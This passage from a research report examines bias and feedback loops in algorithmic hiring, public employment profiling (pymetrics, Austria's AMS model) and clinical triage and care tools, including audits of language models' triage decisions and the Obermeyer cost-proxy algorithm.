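The largest set of records comes from pymetrics, a company that builds hiring algorithms for other firms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. 3.4 million people submitted them between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

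American regulators look for "adverse impact" by comparing how often a procedure selects each group. If software recommends 60% of White applicants for a job and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.8. If the difference is also statistically significant, the job shows adverse impact. This can prompt an investigation but does not by itself make the procedure illegal.

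When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, the software passed this test, recommending 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But the American rules apply to each job separately, and pooling can hide disparities that run in opposite directions in different jobs. Among the positions with enough data, 10.62% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.32% and 14.74%.

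Those two percentages measure where people applied, not how many lost a recommendation because of the disparity. If every group had received recommendations for these positions at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended. That is between a quarter and a third of each group's applications to these positions.

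Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 had done so. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect the true adverse impact to be higher. The disparities appeared even though the games did not openly reveal race and pymetrics tried to remove such differences from each model during development. Models that passed a fairness test in development could evidently still produce disparities among later applicants.

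### Replaying applicants across positions

When many employers use the same vendor, one person can fail the same kind of test repeatedly. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four positions and about 0.02% from all ten. The difference is partly because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so several applications can depend on a single session. Some employers also shared a model, so an applicant received the same score from each.

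Real records contain scores only for the jobs a person applied for. To find out how people would have done for other jobs, Bommasani and colleagues chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their stored game results through its other models. This produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person received recommendations from at least 52 models, so people whom the software had rejected for every job they applied for would have passed for some other job.

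Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They connected models that had applicants in common, assuming that people with one application in common may have similar interests. This increased the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew each person's applications at random from that person's set of models. Each person had to make 25 applications before the share of people rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the outcomes had been independent.

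It is less clear how much of this pattern is due to the shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compared it with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and rejections by different employers were close to independent. But the researchers had designed those applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unconnected recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. As Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, the pymetrics data contain no separate measure of applicants' quality, so the data cannot be used to separate this effect from the vendor's.

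These data show what the models recommended, not whom the employers hired. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection because each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read. This assumption is plausible with so many applications. But earlier research they cite found that when there were fewer, recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people whom software had ranked in the bottom half.

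The data also don't cover retraining, although a feedback loop would be possible because pymetrics trains its models on an employer's current employees. If an employer ordered a new model after using the old one for three years, its employees would include many people the old model had recommended and few it had rejected. The new model would learn to favour people who resemble those employees, and any group the old model had disadvantaged would be scarce among the training examples.

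Early rejections may also lead to later ones even if the algorithm is not retrained, because long unemployment makes an interview less likely. People who are rejected repeatedly may also stop applying. Bommasani and colleagues raise both possibilities but do not measure either.

### Managers who received an algorithm's list

Hiring can become less diverse even if the algorithm treats groups alike. Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, used employment records and job applications from one of Sweden's largest food retailers to compare its traditional recruitment with the algorithmic process it was introducing. Diversity was lower under the new process, contrary to the company's intentions. This was mainly due to how managers interacted with the algorithm, not bias in the algorithm itself.

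Bursell described the process in an interview for Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about mandatory requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements and put the qualified candidates on a list for the managers. People with non-European-sounding names did no worse on the tests than others and appeared on the list in proportion to their numbers, but the managers then rejected a disproportionate share of them. The managers did, however, invite women in proportion to their share of the list.

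The list was balanced, and the traditional process, which recruiters controlled throughout, produced fairly diverse results. Combining the two produced a less diverse result than either. By the recruiters' arithmetic, this could happen only if reliance were negative. More likely, the new process changed how the managers chose.

Bursell and Roumbanis use the term "meta-algorithmic judgment" to analyse how managers respond to automated hiring, but the figures do not show why the managers responded as they did. Bursell suggests that recruiters who run the whole process may create diversity in their own way, even if that way is not the most meritocratic. A manager who receives a finished list may no longer make that effort. Differences between the jobs could also have affected the figures, unless the company assigned vacancies to the two processes at random.

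The Swedish study shows how managers acted on an algorithm's recommendations, which the pymetrics data do not. It does not cover retraining. If the retailer later trained a model on the managers' invitations, the labels would contain a bias against foreign names that the first algorithm did not have. A developer who examined only the first algorithm would not find this bias.

### Why a balanced shortlist may not lead to balanced hiring

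Some firms try to correct a gender imbalance by requiring equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that this can have little effect even if the hiring manager is unbiased.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women of equal average ability apply for ten jobs, and an algorithm shortlists the ten highest-scoring men and the ten highest-scoring women. The shortlisted women are the top third of their group and the men are the top seventh of theirs, so the women's scores are lower on average. If the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, she hires the same ten people she would have hired without the shortlist, about seven men and three women. If her ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, she hires five men and five women on average. The more closely her ranking matches the algorithm's, the less the shortlist increases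 the number of women hired.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis applied this theory to 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. People had screened the applicants, and the data recorded only whether each applicant advanced. The researchers therefore used résumés and job descriptions to train two language models, one to predict the screeners' decisions and the other to predict the hiring managers' decisions. They measured how similar the two stages were by correlating the two sets of predicted scores, with 1 meaning the same ranking and 0 meaning no relationship. They then estimated the effect of balanced shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of the applicants.

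| Type of job | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women on balanced shortlist | Women among those the manager picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Customer service | 0.44 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 50% | 46% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

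On average, about half of the increase remained after the manager's choice, which is a modest effect. Engineering ended with the lowest share of women, but it also had by far the lowest share of female applicants, and its 13-point gain was the largest in the table.

The types of job do not follow the theory neatly. Finance and legal jobs began with the same share of women, and finance ended with a slightly higher share despite its higher correlation. A regression across 254 individual jobs supports the prediction better. After accounting for the share of women among applicants, a higher correlation is associated with fewer women among those picked. But the fitted curve rises again above a correlation of about 0.58, which the theory does not predict.

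The estimated correlations may also be too high, because both models use the same résumés, while a real manager also learns about candidates from interviews. If those impressions make her ranking less like the screener's, a balanced shortlist would achieve more than the table indicates.

In this study, only the link from applications to human decisions is observed. The screening algorithm, the balanced shortlists and their effects are simulated, and "hiring" means passing the first interview. Parasurama and Ipeirotis do not study retraining, but they point out that a model trained on managers' evaluations matches those evaluations as closely as possible. Their theory therefore implies that a firm that repeatedly retrained its screening model on managers' choices could weaken the effect of its own balanced shortlists, even if no manager treated women unfairly. They propose instead an algorithm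 that shortlists men and women whom the manager is predicted to score similarly. In simulations, it increased the share of women with little loss of quality.

### Austria's three categories

Public employment services use similar models to decide how much help to give job seekers. The Austrian service, AMS, developed the system that inspired Scher and colleagues' simulation of targeted training. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the system's method. AMS set out its plans for using the system in *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud.

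| Category | Rule | Planned counselling |
|---|---|---|
| High prospects | Over 66% chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work in the next 7 months | Little |
| Middle prospects | Everyone else | More intensive, within AMS |
| Low prospects | Under 25% chance of at least 180 days' unsubsidised work in the next 24 months | A choice between AMS and an outside provider |

Critics and AMS disagreed about how much support people in the lowest category would get. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, concluded from official documents that they would get less, because AMS wanted to concentrate its spending on the middle category. AMS replied to the ombud that the outside providers offered counselling at least twice as intensive as its own. Both claims can be true, since people could get more counselling but fewer places on expensive training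 courses.

AMS said it focused on the middle category because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people with high or low prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation of the model available on the website of the research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for people with low prospects than for those in the middle. Moving money from the low group to the middle group would therefore not have brought the expected gain in efficiency.

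### How the Austrian model used gender

The model adds up points for a person's characteristics and converts the total *s* into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

In Holl and colleagues' example, for short-term prospects at the start of unemployment, the reference person was a young Austrian man with little schooling but a steady work record. His total was 0.10, which gave him a 52% chance. For an otherwise identical woman, the model subtracted 0.14, which gave her a 49% chance. If she also had care duties, it subtracted another 0.15, and her chance fell to 45%. The model counted care duties only for women, because AMS had found that they did not affect men's chances. Being 50 or over lowered the total much more, by 0.70.

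A lower forecast could lead to more help. A man with a total of 0.70 has a forecast of 67%, which puts him in the high category. An otherwise identical woman has a forecast of 64% and falls into the middle category, where she would receive more support. In the models for the long-term unemployed, being a woman sometimes raised the forecast. AMS reported that women were over-represented in the middle category and under-represented in the other two, while older people and refugees were over-represented in the low category. As Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, the same forecasts can help or harm women depending on which category a service prioritises.

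### How Austria's data would have fed back

AMS planned to update the model with new cases. In Holl and colleagues' example, the developers take cases that began in 2016, count the days each person worked up to 2017, and apply the resulting estimates to people who register in 2018. There were 96 models for different groups, targets and lengths of unemployment. AMS told the ombud that it continually compared forecasts with actual employment and adjusted the weights where necessary.

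If AMS had used the categories to allocate help, its own decisions would have influenced these records. A person who got no training in 2020 because of a low forecast might have stayed unemployed as a result, and the forecast would have looked correct in the records. The long-term target needs two years of observation, so its training data could not have included such a case before 2022. Allhutter and colleagues describe this loop and also point out a conflict of interest, because the better AMS helped people in the low category, the less accurate its forecasts for them would appear.

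The model could also have created a feedback loop through its data about each person. It used their record from the previous four years, including how much they had worked, whether they had been unemployed for 180 days or more, and which programmes they had attended. In Holl and colleagues' example, one long period of unemployment subtracted 0.80 points. If a refusal of help prolonged someone's unemployment, it could therefore have lowered their forecast the next time they lost a job, even if AMS never changed the weights. Attending a training course also subtracted 0.21 points, but this is a correlation and does not show that courses harmed anyone.

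None of these effects has been directly observed. In April 2019, AMS wrote that it had so far only categorised job seekers and had not yet treated anyone differently because of the model. Allhutter and colleagues based their argument on documents because they could not yet observe caseworkers or job seekers using the system. Only the link from past employment records to forecasts and categories has direct evidence.

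### The caseworker's role and the court case

AMS described the computer's result as a second opinion. Its advisers were to question it, discuss it with the job seeker and correct it if necessary, for example to account for motivation or social skills missing from the data. According to training slides from AMS (2020), advisers made the decision, with two exceptions. Fixed rules decided the category for young people and for people who had been promised a job, and a further check called the "Perspektivencheck" could produce a different result from the adviser's.

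Allhutter and colleagues doubted that advisers would have time to make such corrections, because AMS also expected the system to save staff time. Corrections might not have favoured job seekers either, because advisers tended to be more pessimistic than the software, according to a report by Austria's ombudsman board that Allhutter and colleagues cite.

The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020 because it saw no sufficient legal basis for processing the data. AMS won its appeal that December, but a higher court ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court held that the system was not prohibited automated decision-making, because advisers kept full authority over the decision. PPC Land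 reports that the court also found that advisers had been trained and always interviewed the job seeker first.

Eurofound writes that the ruling supports the "continued use" of the system, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had been required to delete all the system's data and that the project is definitively over. The ruling therefore settles what advisers were allowed to do, but provides no evidence of how often they would have disagreed with the system.

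### Poland and longer-running systems

Poland's employment service also used software to sort unemployed people into categories. Caseworkers could change the result but hardly ever did, according to a 2015 study by Niklas and colleagues that Allhutter and colleagues cite. Caseworkers became more suspicious of job seekers who asked how the system had reached its result, which gave the people most likely to notice a mistake a reason not to ask.

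Allhutter and colleagues give no percentage for Poland, and a low rate of changes could have more than one explanation. Caseworkers may have agreed with the categories, lacked the time to question them or wanted to avoid justifying a change. To tell these apart, a researcher would need caseworkers' assessments from before they saw the computer's result. The Polish evidence covers the link from a recommendation to a caseworker's decision. Any effect of the category on people's chances of finding work, or of those outcomes on a later model, is an inference.

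Some other services have used such models for much longer. Kern and colleagues report that Australia introduced its Job Seeker Classification Instrument in the 1990s. It gives each person a score based on 18 factors, which helps determine how much assistance they receive. The service has updated the model several times. If it used recent cases for these updates, later versions learned from data on people whose assistance an earlier version had helped determine. That would be a complete feedback loop in a working system. Measuring its effect on bias would require the weights from each version and a record of the help each person received.

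## Clinical triage and care decisions in use

Hospitals record early decisions about each patient and much of what follows, so their records can show how staff treat different groups. Developers train models on the same records. The evidence from clinical practice mostly covers one step in the feedback loop at a time, either from human decisions to records, from records to a model's recommendations, or from recommendations to care. In this section, bias means a difference in treatment between groups that medical need does not justify, although the records often don't show whether need was equal.

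### How a triage level becomes a label

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. A nurse first checks whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment (level 1) or is at high risk, for example because of new confusion or severe distress (level 2). For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many resources the patient will need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.

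Levels 3 to 5 are therefore forecasts of what other staff will do, and the level can influence what they do. If a level 5 patient goes to a fast track and nobody there orders a test, the record will match the nurse's forecast, even if a test would have found something.

Some developers use these levels as labels. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to children's triage using 117,247 computer-written case descriptions, each paired with a level a nurse had assigned.

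### Group differences in human triage

*Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* (Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 93,728 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between July 2021 and June 2023. In addition to using triage levels, staff at the hospital could call a "trigger" or a "priority assessment". A trigger summoned doctors at once and had mostly objective criteria, such as abnormal vital signs. A priority assessment moved a patient up the queue and could be based on a nurse's concern. The researchers had expected this system to reduce the differences that other hospitals had reported.

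The table compares Black and Hispanic patients with White patients, and patients who preferred a language other than English with those who preferred English. The adjusted figures account for age, sex and triage level.

| Group | Median wait for a doctor | Adjusted extra wait | Adjusted extra time to a decision | Odds ratio for a priority assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31 minutes (White: 24) | 3.2 minutes | 15.0 minutes | 0.72 |
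| Hispanic | 31 minutes (White: 24) | 3.4 minutes | 21.3 minutes | 0.78 |
| Prefers another language | 33 minutes (English: 25) | 4.6 minutes | 17.1 minutes | 0.85 |

Black patients also had lower odds of a trigger, but the gap was smaller, with an odds ratio of 0.88 compared with 0.72 for priority assessments. This would fit a pattern of larger gaps where staff have more discretion. But the analysis did not adjust for vital signs, other illnesses or the patient's complaint, so the gaps may reflect Black patients being less ill on arrival. Adjusting for triage level could also hide some bias. If nurses gave Black patients less urgent levels than they needed, comparing patients within each level would miss the resulting delay.

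In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, Coggan, Bischops and colleagues had more information about illness. They matched children from 339,400 visits to a Boston emergency department on factors that included complaint, first vital signs, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation. Black children's odds of receiving triage level 2 were 0.70 times those of White children. For example, if nurses gave level 2 to 30% of White children, they would give it to about 23% of comparable Black children.

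This may reflect a higher bar for Black children. By Rambachan and Roth's reasoning, those who cleared such a bar should be sicker on average, and doctors should admit them more often. Doctors admitted them less often, with an odds ratio of 0.86. Either the records missed differences in illness, or the admission decisions also differed by race. In the second case, training a model on admission instead of triage level would not avoid the bias.

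Coggan and colleagues also trained a model to predict admission. The model gave the triage level more weight for Black children than for White children, so a nurse's mistake in triaging a Black child might affect the prediction more.

*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) held the illness constant by showing 191 emergency nurses videos of four cases, with White, Black or Hispanic actors playing the same patient. Nurses chose a triage level that was not urgent enough for 18% of White, 22% of Black and 24% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment, the odds ratio for this error, compared with White patients, was 1.68 for Hispanic patients, with a plausible range from 1.002 to 2.82, which was barely statistically significant. The odds ratio for Black patients was 1.53, which was not statistically significant. Only 24% of the invited nurses took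 part. Each version also used a different actor, so some of the difference could come from how convincingly each one acted ill.

Together, these studies make it likely that some triage records contain bias, but they give no reliable figure for how much, so a developer cannot correct the labels by subtracting a known amount.

### Language models and the same patient described twice

Auditors can test a model by changing only one attribute of a patient's case. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) did this with gender, using 9,346 pairs of cases they built from 2011–2019 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where Carreras Tartak and colleagues later measured waits. The two versions in each pair had the same vital signs, complaint and medicines, but one described a woman and the other a man, each with an invented first name to match. Five language models assigned a triage level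 to every version.

All five models changed the urgency level in more than 5% of pairs, the threshold Young and Matthews had set in advance as a sign of a problem. The rate ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Women received the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as men with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.34 times as often with Gemini-3-Flash. Two models were close to even, and with Nemotron-3-Super the ratio was 0.92, a slight disadvantage for men.

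Even when the ratio is near 1, the effect can be sizeable if the model changes its answer often. Gemini changed the level for 11.7% of pairs. If the ratio counts all of them, the woman received the less urgent level in 6.7% of pairs and the man in 5.0%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, Nemotron's figures are 21.0% for women and 22.8% for men, a difference of 1.8 points in the other direction. Nemotron also treats far more individual patients differently, though its errors largely cancel out in the averages.

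DeepSeek showed the strongest gender bias in the paired test, but it passed another common fairness test because its triage levels corresponded to actual hospital admission about equally well for women and men. A model can pass this test and fail the paired one because it compares groups of real patients, while the paired test measures how the result changes when the same patient is described as the other gender.

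Removing name, age and gender from the text reduced Gemini's rate of changed triage levels from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when it was given identical text twice. Agreement with the nurses fell by only 2.3%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered agreement for all five and increased the rate of changed levels for four. But agreement with nurses is an imperfect measure of quality here, because if nurses gave women levels that were not urgent enough, a model that corrected the error would agree with them less.

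*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) uses a language model to study nurses' triage decisions. Researchers at the University of Bordeaux trained the model on local decisions and then switched the patient's gender. According to a summary by Young and Matthews, identical presentations received a less urgent level about 2.1% more often when the patient was described as female rather than male, in data on more than 150,000 admissions. Because the model was trained on nurses' decisions, the study is more relevant to the feedback loop than an audit of a general-purpose model. It suggests that a small gender difference can pass from nurses' decisions into a model, though some of the difference could come from the training.

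### Adding a phrase to a child's record

Aljohani and colleagues tested ten openly available models on 352 real cases from a children's emergency department. They first asked the models for a triage level based on the clinical description alone. Then they added a single phrase stating a detail such as the child's race, insurance or need for an interpreter, and asked again. They instructed the models to ignore such information. One model gave the same level in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases, so the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

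The table shows how often phrases about race or language changed the level for six of the remaining models.

| Model | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on nurses' levels | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 31.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 31.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 27.4% | 44.3% |

Larger models and medically trained models were not reliably more stable. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer for 26% of the additions on 245 textbook-style cases, compared with 53% on real records, perhaps because real records are more ambiguous.

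Any added phrase can change the level a model chooses, so a change is not necessarily discrimination. The model trained on nurses' levels changed its answer for 4.8% of children after the phrase "White" and for 4.3% after "Black". Comparing the effects of two phrases is more informative. The original Qwen model chose a more urgent level in 17.1% of cases when told that the child needed an interpreter, compared with 4.8% when told that the child spoke English. This is the opposite of the pattern in Boston, where patients who preferred a language other than English waited longer.

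Training on the urgency levels nurses assigned did not remove every difference. The adapted model chose a less urgent level for 18 of the 352 children after a phrase about a well-off neighbourhood was added, but for only 4 after one about a deprived neighbourhood. It did the same for 37 children when the added text said they had arrived during a busy night or weekend, although crowding does not change how ill a child is. To check that the model responded to relevant additions, the researchers also added real danger signs. The model raised the urgency of every case in which the child was now having a seizure.

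The adapted model's low figures are encouraging, but they do not show that the nurses' labels were unbiased. If nurses had rated one group's complaints as milder than they were, the model could have learned to do the same from the clinical description. It would then make the same mistake with or without the added phrase, and the result would count as stable in this audit.

In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 details that can stand in for a patient's group, including housing, missed appointments and means of transport. Zhang wrote a favourable and an unfavourable version of each and added them to 220 records from the same Boston hospital. For three quarters of the details, gpt-4o-mini gave the two versions significantly different average triage levels. It rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance.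 White patients come by ambulance more often than Black patients at the same triage level, so this could favour White patients even if the model is never given their race.

However, some of the details contained medical information. In the ambulance version, there was a delay in finding transport, while in the car version, the patient had recognised the symptoms promptly. A nurse might reasonably respond to that difference too. Zhang's study is therefore stronger evidence of how a proxy could work than of how often a model goes wrong.

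All these audits test model outputs, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. The audits do not show whether nurses would follow the recommendations or whether a hospital would later train a model on the results. But a recommended triage level tells staff how to act, and advice in that form swayed clinicians in the crisis-hotline experiment.

### Triage support in working departments

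TriageGO, the tool that Levin and colleagues studied, learns from patients' outcomes instead of the triage levels nurses assigned. It recommends levels 1 and 2 based on its forecasts of critical care and emergency surgery, and uses its forecast of admission to help choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. For these less urgent patients, its recommendations therefore depend on earlier decisions about whom to admit. If a hospital admitted patients from one group less readily than equally ill patients from another, the recommended levels could reflect that.

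Care decisions could also create a feedback loop. If fast-track staff miss a serious illness and send the patient home, the tool's low-risk forecast looks correct, unless the developer's outcome label includes a later return to the hospital or death.

Three emergency departments in one American health system introduced the tool between 2021 and 2023. Patients shifted from level 3 to levels 4 and 5, and the published percentages imply that the share at the two most urgent levels also fell, from about 27% to 25%. The median visit shortened by 19 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. These averages do not show whether the patients who moved to less urgent levels came equally from all groups, or whether they had been rated too urgent before.

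*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a short research letter, compares fairness before and after an AI triage tool was introduced at several sites. A notice for a webinar by the researchers, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), describes greater accuracy in detecting severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups", but gives no figures for any group, so it does not show how large the improvement was. Three of the letter's seven authors, including Hinson and Levin, had positions at Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a company in the same group as the tool's developer.

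Even a clear improvement in such a before-and-after comparison would need careful interpretation. If the measure of severe illness includes admission, it depends partly on the decisions of doctors who may have seen the triage level. Recording the levels nurses assign to the same patients without the recommendation would help to separate their judgement from its influence.

Results of this kind remain rare. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, lists fairness among the main gaps in the evidence and reports that most studies come from a single centre. Evidence from general practice is even scarcer. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 22 triage studies, none of which used data from real patients in general practice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled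 triage tools in primary care*, a later systematic review, found only four studies that met its criteria, and their results varied too much to average meaningfully.

### When spending stood in for need

The best-known study of bias in a working healthcare algorithm concerns long-term care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the spending-based algorithm that Isley and colleagues cite. A large American teaching hospital used this commercial tool to choose patients for a programme that offered more nursing support and easier access to appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol their other patients above the 55th percentile.

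The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance records, including earlier diagnoses, medicines and spending. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

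Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so comparing 17.7% with 12% would not have revealed a shortage.

The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of information with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The patients and the inputs stayed the same, so the choice of label accounts for the difference.

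Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected only a small part of the bias. A doctor can more easily reject a patient the tool recommends than notice one it omits.

Past access to care could affect later predictions. A patient outside the programme sees fewer specialists, receives fewer diagnoses and spends less, which lowers next year's forecast. But the programme also aims to prevent expensive emergencies. If it succeeds, a participant's costs could fall, making them look healthier than they are. The gap could therefore widen or narrow. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias of one model and did not study whether retraining changed it.

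After the researchers contacted the developer, the two teams tested a label that combined health with cost. In a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, the new label reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators asked the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The 84% figure measures the change in the algorithm's predictions, not how many hospitals adopted the new label or whether more Black patients then received help.

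### A calculator for birth after a caesarean

Race can also enter a score openly. A woman who has had a caesarean may attempt a vaginal birth next time or plan another operation. Grobman, Lai and colleagues (2007), in *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, produced a widely used formula for the chance that an attempt succeeds. It adds up a total, *s*, and converts it into a probability in the same way as Austria's job-seeker model:

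$$\begin{aligned}s={}&3.766-0.039\,\text{age}-0.060\,\text{BMI}-0.671\,B-0.680\,H\\&+0.888\,V+1.003\,A-0.632\,R.\end{aligned}$$

BMI is the woman's body mass index before pregnancy. *B* is 1 if she is Black, *H* if she is Hispanic, *V* if she has ever given birth vaginally, *A* if she has done so after a caesarean, and *R* if she had her caesarean for a reason likely to recur. Each is 0 otherwise.

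The formula gives a 65% chance for a White woman of 35 with a BMI of 30 and none of these other features, and 48% for an otherwise identical Black or Hispanic woman. American professional guidance says that women with a chance of at least 60% to 70% have no more complications if they attempt labour than if they plan a caesarean. A clinician who treated 60% as a cut-off would therefore encourage the White woman to attempt labour and discourage the Black or Hispanic woman. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) made this formula a main example in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a critique of race adjustment in medicine, and warned that it could steer women of colour, who already had more caesareans, away from labour.

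The advice also affects which births can be used to train a later version of the formula. If a woman plans a caesarean, there is no record of whether labour would have succeeded, so only women who attempt labour have an outcome label. If clinicians encouraged only the most promising Black women to try, those women might do better than the formula predicted, and retraining could raise the forecast, as in Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal. But a doctor who expects failure may also turn to surgery sooner during labour, which would help make the low forecast come true.

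In 2021, Grobman and colleagues published a version that omitted race and ethnicity and included treatment for chronic high blood pressure as a predictor. It ranked women about as accurately as the old version, with an AUC of about 0.75.

The race terms would no longer cause different forecasts for the three women in the example. Accuracy figures cannot show whether women's choices changed. To find out, a hospital would have to compare how often women in each group attempted labour before and after the switch, and ideally compare that change with the change at hospitals that switched at another time. Without the second comparison, the hospital could mistake the effects of new counselling practices or public criticism of the old formula for an effect of the switch.

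### Nursing-home stays and an insurer's forecast

In the cases so far, staff could depart from a recommendation without an obvious penalty, but employers can also reward agreement with a forecast. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the news site STAT, based on internal documents and accounts from former employees, that the company told staff to keep stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides care and does not decide coverage.

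For one patient forecast to stay 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, staff could allow some longer stays but would have to balance them with shorter ones.

A lawsuit that patients' families filed in Minnesota in November 2023 goes further, alleging that the insurer used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and that the tool had a 90% error rate. That figure is based on denials reversed on appeal, and the complaint says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate can't be taken as the error rate for all patients. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. At that stage, a court assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish them.

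*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a US Senate subcommittee's report, uses the insurer's own records to show that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rate rose while the company was automating more of its reviews, but the figures do not isolate the effect of nH Predict. They also concern requests for care, while the reported staff targets concerned the length of stays.

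If the reports about the targets are correct, reliance on the tool was unusually strong and would distort the records used to judge it. Suppose the tool forecasts 20 days for a patient who needs 26. If coverage ends on day 20 and the patient cannot afford to stay, the nursing home records a stay of 20 days. The forecast then appears correct, and a model retrained on such stays would learn to predict 20 days again. As with the intensive-care patients who never received ECMO, the records don't show what would have happened with more care. Readmissions, deaths and successful appeals could still reveal some of the error, but a developer who judged the tool by length of stay alone would see almost none of it.

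## Why these loops are hard to detect

A hospital can keep careful records of its triage tool for years and still not know whether the tool's past advice is biasing newer versions. Ordinary records cover what happened with the tool in use, but testing for a feedback loop also requires some idea of what would have happened without it. In this section, bias means an unjustified difference in how people or models treat groups.

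### The missing unaided decision

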